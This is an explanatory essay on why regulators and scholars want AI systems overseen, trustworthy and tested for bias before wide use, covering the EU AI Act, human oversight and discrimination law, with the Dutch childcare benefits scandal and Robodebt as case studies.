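# Why Regulators and Scholars Want AI Overseen, Trusted and Tested for Bias Before Wide Use

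## The demand and its terms

Banks, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Many regulators and scholars argue that no organisation should use such a system widely until people can control it, it deserves trust, and someone has tested it for discrimination. The European Union's 2024 AI Act turns this argument into law, and other countries have adopted parts of it. People often treat the three conditions as one, but they require different work, and a system can meet one while failing another.

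### A million loan applications

Suppose a bank receives a million loan applications a year from individuals and wants a model to decide them. The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting from their income, debts and payment history. The bank lends to everyone whose estimated risk falls below a cut-off. If the model gets only 1% of cases wrong, it still misjudges 10,000 people a year.

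Human oversight would require the bank to give people the means to watch the model and to correct, override or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so the bank would have to assign the job to particular people, train them and give them real power to intervene. The paper measures oversight's success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, and an overseer who changes nothing for applicants would achieve little by that measure.

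The demand for trust would require the bank to have, and be able to show, good grounds for relying on the model. The bank would need evidence that the model accurately predicts default for the kind of people who apply, and records that an outsider could check.

To rule out unlawful bias, the bank would have to compare the model's results across groups before launch. If the model approves 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 60% from another, the bank then has to find out what causes the gap and whether the law permits it, which the test alone will not show.

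In the EU this model would be a high-risk system, the AI Act's term for a system whose listed use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is included because a score often determines whether a person can get essential services, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The classification depends on the system's purpose, so it excludes models that assess only companies and those meant mainly to detect fraud. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, opposes suggestions to exempt systems built on linear and logistic regression, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. Although these statistical methods are old and simple, a refusal affects the applicant in the same way whichever method produced it.

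### When the control applies, and to whom

An advance control, which lawyers call *ex ante*, is a condition that a system must meet before anyone may sell or use it. The usual forms are testing, documentation and official approval. The central one in the AI Act is the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a system meets the legal requirements. According to the European Commission, the provider must do this before the system goes on the market or into service, so our imaginary bank could not run the model for a year before assessing it.

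Liability afterwards, or *ex post*, leaves the bank free to start using the model, but the bank may face compensation claims, fines or a ban if the model harms people. The choice between advance controls and liability largely determines who bears the burden of not knowing whether a model is harmful. Advance controls impose expense and delay on the bank even if the model would have hurt nobody. With liability alone, applicants bear the harm until somebody proves it, and a person who has received one refusal letter can't see the approval rates for other groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that discrimination arising from seemingly neutral rules can stay hidden, yet the victim must first present a plausible case. Most legal systems use both kinds of control.

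The duties also depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys a scoring model from a software company is a deployer, while a bank that builds the model for itself is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes how the Commission's original proposal for the Act required providers to build systems that people can oversee and deployers to supply the people to oversee them.

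None of this binds the bank yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk obligations. They will apply to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as access to essential services, from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

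Most discussions of oversight use a spatial metaphor. A person *in the loop* takes part in each decision, while a person *on the loop* watches the system and steps in when needed. "In the loop" is used loosely enough to cover both a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation and an annotator who labels training data.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the metaphor with a causal test of whether decisions would still be made if the person were removed. If they would not, the person is in the loop, a role Baum and Laux call constitutive and compare to a gate. If decisions are made by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, the person is on the loop, a role they call corrective and compare to a switch.

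The bank could require a loan officer to press "approve" or "refuse" on each of the model's recommendations before anything happens, or it could let the model send out decisions by itself while a supervisor follows them on a screen and can hold any of them back. The two arrangements can look almost identical from outside, but when no staff are present, lending stops under the first and continues under the second. A scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 puts a computer that acts only on human approval at level 5 and one that allows a limited time for a veto at level 6. The second arrangement is only one step further on that scale, but Baum and Laux think it changes the person's role in kind.

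Neither position amounts to oversight by itself. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is in a position to monitor the system and intervene, and is systematically prepared to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. The bank's million applications come to 4,000 a day over 250 working days. Ten loan officers would each have 400 files, which leaves a little over a minute per file in an eight-hour day. An officer with that workload will probably learn to accept whatever the model suggests. She is still in the loop, since no loan goes out without her, but she oversees nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. A supervisor who never looks at the screen doesn't oversee anything either, so on Baum and Laux's account being on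 the loop is necessary for oversight but not sufficient.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A bank could satisfy that wording by adding a clerk to the process. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, and Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run means of intervening may protect applicants better than a token approval step. They are right about the wording, but the two laws differ less in practice. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2017 that oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture, as Laux noted in 2023.

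The vocabulary remains unsettled. In his 2023 article, Laux counted officials who decide with an AI's help as "first-degree" overseers, but in their joint paper, Baum and Laux place oversight outside the chain of decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses "in the loop" for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. The distinction between deciding with an AI and overseeing it is useful even if one rejects Baum and Laux's labels. A bank that reports "a human approves every loan" has described its workflow, but that description doesn't show whether anyone would catch a failing model.

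The loan officer who decides files could also be responsible for raising the alarm when the model goes wrong. Baum and Laux see a conflict there, because she would be checking a process she helps to run. She also sees one file at a time, so she can't see a gap between approval rates of 70% and 60% in any single file. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, which catches individual errors, from systemic oversight, in which people study results in bulk and can have the model retrained. They add a compliance layer to enforce legal and contractual duties. The bank needs someone to read the monthly approval rates as well as the files.

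The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. The class depends on the system's purpose, so a credit-scoring model stays in it even if a clerk is involved.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have. Trustworthiness is the quality in a system, or in the organisation behind it, that would justify that attitude. One can exist without the other, since the public may shun an accurate, well-tested model or trust a poor one.

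Oversight itself can produce the second mistake. Laux cites 2021 research by Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. If the bank wrote to applicants that "a member of our staff reviewed your application", and the reviewer was the officer with a minute per file, their trust might rise even though the model had not changed. Laux considers such trust misplaced and says it could harm the people who hold it.

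European officials want AI to be both trustworthy and trusted, partly so that more people will use it. The European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that the high-risk requirements create a single market for trustworthy AI and promote "trust and AI uptake". Laux explains that people who trust a technology are more likely to use it, and that its use brings economic and social benefits. The argument assumes that rules improve AI systems, that better systems gain public trust, and that trust increases use. Each of these is a factual claim, and a law could achieve one effect without achieving the next.

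### Bias and unlawful discrimination

In regulatory debates, bias usually means a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or outcomes. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for an estimate that is systematically off. If a bank's model puts one group's default risk at 8% when only 5% of its members default, the model is statistically biased, and the bank turns away people who would have repaid. But approval rates can differ between groups without such an error. If the estimates are accurate for everyone and one group has lower incomes, the bank will approve fewer of its members. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) distinguishes both from discrimination, since bias can cause discrimination and a difference in outcomes between groups does not necessarily amount to it.

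In law, discrimination means treating a protected group worse without justification. European law recognises two forms, which *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) pairs with their American names. Direct discrimination ("disparate treatment") means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, as the bank would if its model gave applicants lower scores because of their ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination ("disparate impact") arises when a practice that looks neutral, such as giving lower scores to certain postcodes, puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

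A practice that would otherwise count as indirect discrimination is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding bad loans is surely a legitimate aim, but the bank would have more trouble showing that it needs postcodes when it already has income and payment history. A judge has to weigh this case by case, which is why *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, warns that a court may find a system discriminatory even though it passes a fairness metric. A court may also find that a disadvantage measured by a metric is justified.

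The legal status of a gap can change even if its size does not. In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For decades it recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for unequal results without intending to discriminate. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that removed the test. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* explains that the amended text still covers neutral criteria that a lender uses as intentional proxies for protected traits. Since 21 July, a ten-point gap that would require justification in Europe gives an American applicant no claim under the federal credit regulation unless there was intent. Courts may disagree with the CFPB. In the earlier of two lawsuits, the parties will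 file arguments until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*.

A victory for the plaintiffs might come too late for some applicants. The Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. *ECOA's Safe Harbor*, in National Law Review, argues that any restored liability would therefore apply only to future conduct.

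### Who wants what

Rights bodies, such as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, want organisations to examine a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it on people. The European Commission shares that aim and also wants a single market in which people trust AI enough to use it. Equality advocates want lenders and employers to answer for unequal effects as well as hostile intent, and the National Urban League has sued over the American credit rule on those grounds, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Those who fear loss of control are concerned with systems so capable that people might be unable to correct them or shut them down. Critics of advance rules object that testing and paperwork hold back useful products because of harms that may never occur, and many would rather punish harms after they occur. Critics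 of human oversight doubt that people can provide it. Ben Green, whose 2022 survey of oversight policies Laux discusses, concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job that such policies assign to them.

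## Why controls should come before wide use

The case for checking AI systems in advance holds even if people are just as biased. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which preceded the AI Act, describes bias and discrimination as "inherent risks of any societal or economic activity" and accepts that human decisions can be biased too. But the Commission worried that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people, "without the social control mechanisms that govern human behaviour".

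The Commission did not list those mechanisms, but any bank has some. A loan officer who turns down everyone from one part of town has colleagues who may notice, and an applicant can ask to see somebody else. Even if nobody stops her, her prejudice affects only the files she handles. The argument from scale is that a model that replaces her and all her colleagues can repeat one mistake across every file within days. The people it harms may never find out, and repair can take years.

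### One model in place of many judgements

Suppose a town has three banks, and each wrongly refuses 1% of creditworthy applicants. If the banks make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three wrongly refuse the same person is one in a million. If they all run the same model on the same data, the chance is one in a hundred. Each bank is as accurate as before, but their errors now fall on the same people, so applying to another bank no longer helps.

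When many organisations rely on the same AI systems, scholars call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. One cause is that few organisations can afford to build their own systems, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested its effects using datasets from fairness research. When decision-makers shared training data, the same people were reliably more likely to lose out with all of them. Results were mixed when they shared foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on how developers had adapted them.

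Buying models from different suppliers may offer less protection against shared errors than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Test questions differ greatly from loan applications, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to lending, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

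Researchers disagree about how much harm results when many organizations use the same algorithm, and Raghavan has co-written papers on both sides. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it would be the more accurate choice for any one member alone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argued that the danger of shutting people out is smaller than critics suppose. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, because a firm that loses its first choice hires the next candidate on its list.

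That reply works for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a threshold, a candidate would have better chances with many algorithms than with one. Lending is closer to the threshold case, at least at a bank that lends to everyone below a risk cut-off. A search for benefit fraud is also closer to it, since no quota limits how many people an agency can wrongly accuse.

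Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, which supports testing it before launch. Suppose that anyone who learns a bank's lending rules has a 1% chance of badly misreading a particular rule. Among 1,000 loan officers, about ten will misread it, harming about 1% of the applicants it affects. With a single model, there is a 99% chance that none of those applicants are harmed and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but the bank would have to check all 1,000 officers to find the ten who misread the rule, whereas one good test of the model could catch the error before it harmed anyone.

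### A pilot and a full launch

The harm from a faulty system grows with its speed and with the time people take to repair it:

wrong decisions = error rate × decisions per day × days until repair

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to make 50,000 decisions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the agency needs 90 days to find and fix the fault. By then it will have made 45,000 wrong decisions (0.01 × 50,000 × 90). An official who handled 50 cases a day with the same error rate would make 45 in that time. A pilot of 5,000 cases at that error rate would produce 50 wrong decisions, few enough for staff to investigate and correct each one.

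The number of days is the hardest term to estimate, because someone has to notice the fault and admit it before anyone can fix it. Victims often can't tell that they have a case, and the White Paper adds that even enforcement authorities may be unable to check how an opaque system reached a decision. Under the formula, though, repairing a fault in nine days would prevent as many wrong decisions as cutting the model's error rate to a tenth. Testing before launch reduces the error rate, and monitoring after launch shortens the delay. Some critics would rely mostly on liability after the fact, which they expect to give companies enough reason to test and monitor.

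Some researchers want AI systems that affect more people to be checked more thoroughly. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, proposed that systems affecting tens of millions of Europeans should receive more scrutiny than those affecting thousands, and added that this could help smaller companies. They were also wary of pilots, because people in a pilot can lose money or be refused help, and in a high-risk field the harm can be unacceptable. They therefore wanted an independent testing centre to be involved from the pilot stage.

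A pilot is also unlikely to reveal rare harms. If a harm occurs in one case in 100,000, the chance that it never appears in 5,000 cases is (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000, or about 95%. The agency would probably see no sign of the harm and launch. In its first 90 days it would make 4.5 million decisions and harm about 45 people. The agency would need a pilot of about 300,000 cases, equal to six days of full operation, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such harm before launch.

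Small groups pose a similar problem. If a minority makes up 1% of applicants, a pilot of 5,000 includes about 50 of its members. The agency should expect an average of 0.5 errors among them at the general error rate of 1%, and two errors at four times that rate, too small a difference to detect reliably. It could add more members of the group to the test or run the model on old files, but only if someone has thought to check that group.

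### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. An agency that adopts an AI system, for example, may by then have let its experienced staff go, connected other software to the model and spent the savings.

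Supporters of advance controls usually cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to act early, but it is equally a reason to doubt that early tests will reveal what needs fixing, because a pilot can miss a rare harm. Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies and decisions that remain easy to correct. For the welfare agency, that would mean expanding in steps, say from 5,000 cases to 50,000 and then 500,000, with a check at each step and enough trained staff to return to the old procedure. At the last step, the agency would probably find the harm that affects one case in 100,000 while it could still turn back.

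### The comparison with medicines

Medicines licensing is the most familiar system of this kind. A manufacturer usually tests a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, and a regulator examines the results before the company may sell it. Like the agency's pilot, trials of that size miss rare problems, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Belfield and colleagues preferred an analogy with engineering. A builder must meet strict safety requirements before putting up a bridge, and they saw no sense in setting weaker ones for the self-driving car that crosses it.

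The comparison with medicines works fairly well for a credit-scoring model. The model has one purpose and a known population, and the bank can check its predictions against what borrowers later repay. But the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Drug-style licensing fits badly for general-purpose software that keeps changing. A licensed tablet contains the same molecule from year to year, but a software company can replace its model every few weeks, so the version that passed the test may no longer be in use. The Commission wrote in its 2020 White Paper that existing product safety law concentrated on risks present at the time of sale, whereas updates and machine learning can create new ones later. Regulators also license a drug for particular conditions at particular doses, but a general-purpose language model can do tasks as different as drafting a letter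 and ranking job applicants, and no trial could cover everything its users might ask of it.

Belfield and colleagues wanted to keep the advance test and add later checks for software updates and for systems that go on learning in use. They would also extend the requirements to companies that supply multi-purpose components, since the fault may lie in a component. The rules would still need to specify how large a change should trigger a new test. A company may have to delay an urgent security fix if every update requires one, but if few updates do, the approval will soon apply to a version that is no longer in use.

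### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a "risk classification model" to find incorrect and fraudulent claims for childcare benefit, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021). The model included a self-learning algorithm that drew up risk profiles of applicants. Officials then examined the claims that the model rated as risky and decided themselves whether to stop payments and reclaim money. They often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

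The scandal drove tens of thousands of families into debt or other serious trouble. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated how the office that ran the benefit used applicants' nationality. About 583,000 households received the benefit. The trade publication Computable reports that the office should have deleted its records of dual nationality, which has no bearing on entitlement, by January 2014, but kept and used them. The authority called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as translated in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* of 25 November 2021, it fined the finance minister €2.75 million, eight years after the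 model was introduced.

An outside examiner with a list of the data in use could have questioned the nationality records before launch, without any advanced statistics. The case is therefore good evidence for checking such systems in advance, but weaker evidence that the algorithm caused the whole disaster. Testing the risk model would not have stopped officials from reclaiming a year's money over a missing receipt.

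Later Dutch advice, published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2024), would require public bodies to examine and deal with the risk of discrimination before they use automated risk selection, and to reassess it periodically. The official handling a case would also have to understand how the automated process works.

### Robodebt

The Australian government set up the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. The scheme involved no machine learning. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), its system took a person's income from tax office records, divided it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told the benefits agency for each fortnight. If the two differed and the person supplied nothing further, the government raised a debt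 based on the average.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, loses her job and claims benefit from January, truthfully reporting no income. The system spreads her earnings over the 26 fortnights of the financial year, compares the resulting A$500 a fortnight with the zero she reported, and treats her as overpaid. Many welfare recipients have casual or seasonal work, so the method was bound to fail often. Officials had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Automation removed those checks and multiplied the number of cases. The Commission feared something similar from AI, but a law that applied only to machine learning would not have covered this system.

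The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. The judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" and said that many of those affected were vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or challenge the claims.

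Officials had strong warnings before the launch. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of a later public inquiry's findings, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff worked out by hand. Government lawyers had also advised that the method might be unlawful. In a pilot with 2,600 people in May and June 2015, about 60% did not respond when the department running the pilot tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but never sent it, and the scheme started on 1 July.

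Robodebt therefore had both a test and a pilot, but neither was a condition of launch, and nobody outside the government had to approve the results. Belfield and colleagues had this kind of weakness in mind when they argued that organisations should not assess their own work. An outside examiner would still have needed honest information. The inquiry found that two departments had acted to deceive the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, when he looked into the scheme in 2017.

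By then the scheme was also entrenched, as Collingridge described. The government's plan for a balanced budget included its expected savings, and the inquiry concluded that stopping was never an option for the staff who ran it. The inquiry considered the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality apparent by the beginning of 2017. If the government had stopped then, the scheme would have lasted 18 months. Instead, the government added a manual step before averaging and continued the scheme for almost three more years.

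The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language when they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek a review, and make their algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias.

Repaying and compensating victims has taken far longer than the scheme lasted. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, on top of refunds and an earlier A$112 million settlement. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion and reports that the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme. People who chose a fixed sum should receive it between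 October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

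## Why a person must be able to intervene

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check. The software had wrongly flagged her using data gathered from the web, and the error came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. He treats it as perhaps the most powerful worry behind a legal right to a human decision, though he goes on to reject such a right.

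An official could have helped Taylor by correcting the error, by hearing her side, or by answering for the refusal afterwards. Laux lists better performance, dignity and accountability among the usual rationales for human oversight. People often appeal to them together, but they call for different powers. To correct errors, an agency needs a reviewer who is right when the software is wrong, and if it can't find one, it may do better with no reviewer. A hearing may matter even when the software is more accurate than any official. Answering for a decision requires some control over how the office decides, which the official who reads the files may not have.

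### Correcting errors

In *Strange Loops* (2019), Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser describe a machine-learning system that sorted pneumonia patients by risk and rated those with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well in the past because doctors had given them much better care than other patients received. A hospital that relied on the rating alone might have withheld that care. A doctor who knew why they had done well could still use the system but ignore this rating.

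A doctor can know things about a patient that the data leave out. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data and exclude qualitative facts, which changes the nature of the decision. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that in child-welfare screening, staff who could consider extra information and override a risk score got better results.

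But a reviewer can also spoil decisions that were right:

errors after review = errors the reviewer misses + correct decisions she reverses

Suppose an agency's software refuses 10,000 applications and 200 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all and catches half of the errors removes 100. If she also reverses 2% of the 9,800 correct refusals, she adds 196 errors, and the total rises from 200 to 296. Better software makes it harder for her to help. If it made only 50 errors, the same reviewer would raise the total to 224.

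If she is there only to make corrections, the agency should remove her. Some aircraft manufacturers have reasoned this way. Laux describes "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error. Other manufacturers let the pilot override the system. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to direct overseers not to interfere when doing so would increase risk or worsen performance.

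### Being heard

Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain herself to a person who can understand her and change the outcome. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat dignity and legitimacy as values separate from accuracy. They cite an argument by Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that equality requires the roles of decision-maker and affected person to be reversible, as when a judge may one day stand before another judge. Improving a model's accuracy does not make its role reversible, because the model will never apply for housing itself.

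*Strange Loops* is mainly about what happens when a person only seems to be deciding. It counts someone as in the loop only if she has meaningful influence over particular cases, so the programmer who built the system doesn't qualify. It separates this from whether a person appears to be involved, which gives four combinations of actual and apparent involvement. The paper calls the combination in which a person only appears to be involved "skeuomorphic", a designers' word for a feature kept from an older object, like the shutter click of a phone camera.

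| | A person can influence the case | No person can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| **It looks as if a person decides** | Manifest humanity: an ordinary court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk who can only pass on the result |
| **It looks automatic** | Faux automation: human moderators working unseen behind a platform's filter | Full automation: a lottery |

In one example, a clerk at a motor vehicle office tells a driver that an insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions. Because the driver is facing a person, he thinks a good argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to accept one. The driver has lost a real opportunity to contest the decision and may not realise it. Voters also can't judge whether they want a kind of decision automated if they think people still make it. In faux automation, where people do work that appears automated, users make the opposite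 mistake and blame an algorithm for what a moderator did.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think full automation may be best for routine, low-stakes enforcement and for lotteries, where nobody should be judging who deserves to win. A hearing is more useful when the outcome depends on what somebody did, needs or can explain.

An EU copyright directive makes platforms liable for illegal uploads unless they monitor what users post and block protected works. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the rule because of its effect on freedom of expression. The Court dismissed the action in April 2022 (Case C-401/19), as SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17* (2022) reports. But the Court also stated in its judgment that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" where an automated process interferes with fundamental rights.

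The Court accepted automated filtering, so its statement supports stronger protection but does not establish a general right to a human decision. The directive requires human review only when a user complains after the filter has acted. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), which quotes the passage, asks why human intervention lends legitimacy and whether a person's presence is largely symbolic. It also criticises European law for trusting people because their flaws are familiar.

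### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes about decisions in which the state gives people benefits or coerces them. People choose a model's training data, goal and settings, so even an automated decision has a human part. Huq concludes that a right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person gets involved after the software has classified someone. He looks for a general justification for such a right and finds none.

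Huq thinks that machines will often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, and that a human check may undo this advantage. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm, and differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply. He concludes that if the aim is accuracy, the law should encourage better machines.

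Huq denies that a human decision-maker necessarily shows more respect for a person's dignity than a machine does. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who glances at the file and takes a dislike to her. Software doesn't judge her in that way, and Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to for that reason. An official also can't always explain a complex model better than another program can. Huq suspects that the dignity argument otherwise rests on a taste for human contact that our children may not share.

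This is a good objection to making everyone see an official, but a weaker one to letting people ask for one, because a claimant who would find the meeting humiliating doesn't have to ask. Huq's doubts about explanation have become more persuasive since 2020, however, because a language model can now read a claimant's letter, reply in plain words and ask what she meant. Defenders of a hearing therefore can't simply say that only a person would understand her. They need the argument about reversible roles, or some other reason why she is owed an answer from a human being.

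Huq also considers a right limited to people who have lost something and want to appeal. He doubts that those with the best cases would be the ones to use it, because wealth, class and knowledge may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits are. Officials also can't easily tell an honest claimant, such as Catherine Taylor, from a schemer, whom he names Elizabeth. A mistaken reversal also does harm, because the money could have gone to somebody in need.

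How much this matters depends on how much more likely wrongly refused people are to appeal than others. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong. If a random 1,000 people appeal, only 20 have a good case. The reviewer corrects ten errors and adds about 20 by granting bad appeals, so Huq is right in that case. But if the 1,000 include half of the people wrongly refused, she corrects 50 errors and adds 18, which reduces the total to 168 even though nine in ten appellants have no case. She would increase the total only if she granted more than about 5.6% of the bad appeals. People who know that a record is false have an obvious reason to appeal, so wrongly refused people seem likely to appeal at a higher rate.

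Victims who stay silent are harder to protect. Most people in the Robodebt pilot never replied to the department, so a right to human intervention that they had to request would have done little for them.

Huq also argues that when the law lists the relevant facts in advance, as many benefit rules do, there is little point in letting a claimant offer new ones. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour, for example, makes only one fact relevant, whereas an order to "drive reasonably" makes many circumstances relevant. But Taylor's problem was a false flag, not an unforeseen circumstance. Even when a rule is precise, someone still has to establish whether the facts are true of the applicant.

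Huq would deal with bad records by auditing and improving the whole system. He worries that fixing cases one at a time uses up scarce money and leaves a poor system in place. He adds that an error does not by itself wrong the person who suffers it, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But criminal courts also hear appeals, so the comparison hardly shows that a claimant should be denied an appeal. Individual review and audits can also support each other. Huq allows that single cases may help reveal systemic faults, and an auditor with only the faulty database might never discover that Taylor's entry was wrong.

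Huq takes more care over the complaint that software judges people by statistics about others. He sees no general wrong in using such statistics for predictions, because governments require seat belts based on population-wide evidence. Findings about the past can be different. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past can see it, and would have seen another colour if there had been one. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's won't deter them, because that evidence doesn't depend on what they did. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern and gives the individual no grounds for complaint. That seems too quick. If an agency accuses a parent of fraud because similar parents have cheated, she can object on her own behalf that the evidence would look the same if she were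 honest.

Huq would replace a universal right to human review with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the state could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual standards. The system would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. He excludes decisions that lack good data or a measurable outcome to predict, and those that involve ethical judgement. The exclusion for ethical judgement could cover a good deal of welfare work, such as deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Solove and Matsumi argue that judgements about people's lives raise moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. Huq makes a strong case against a universal right to human review, but his exclusions leave room for review on request where someone disputes a fact or the rule calls for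 a moral judgement.

### Answering for the decision

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The safety driver, who sat at the wheel to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency, later faced possible manslaughter charges. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. It uses the term for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of an impact.

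Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

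Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, including a control room that displayed the plant's condition poorly, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe was clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they were blamed while the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do were overlooked.

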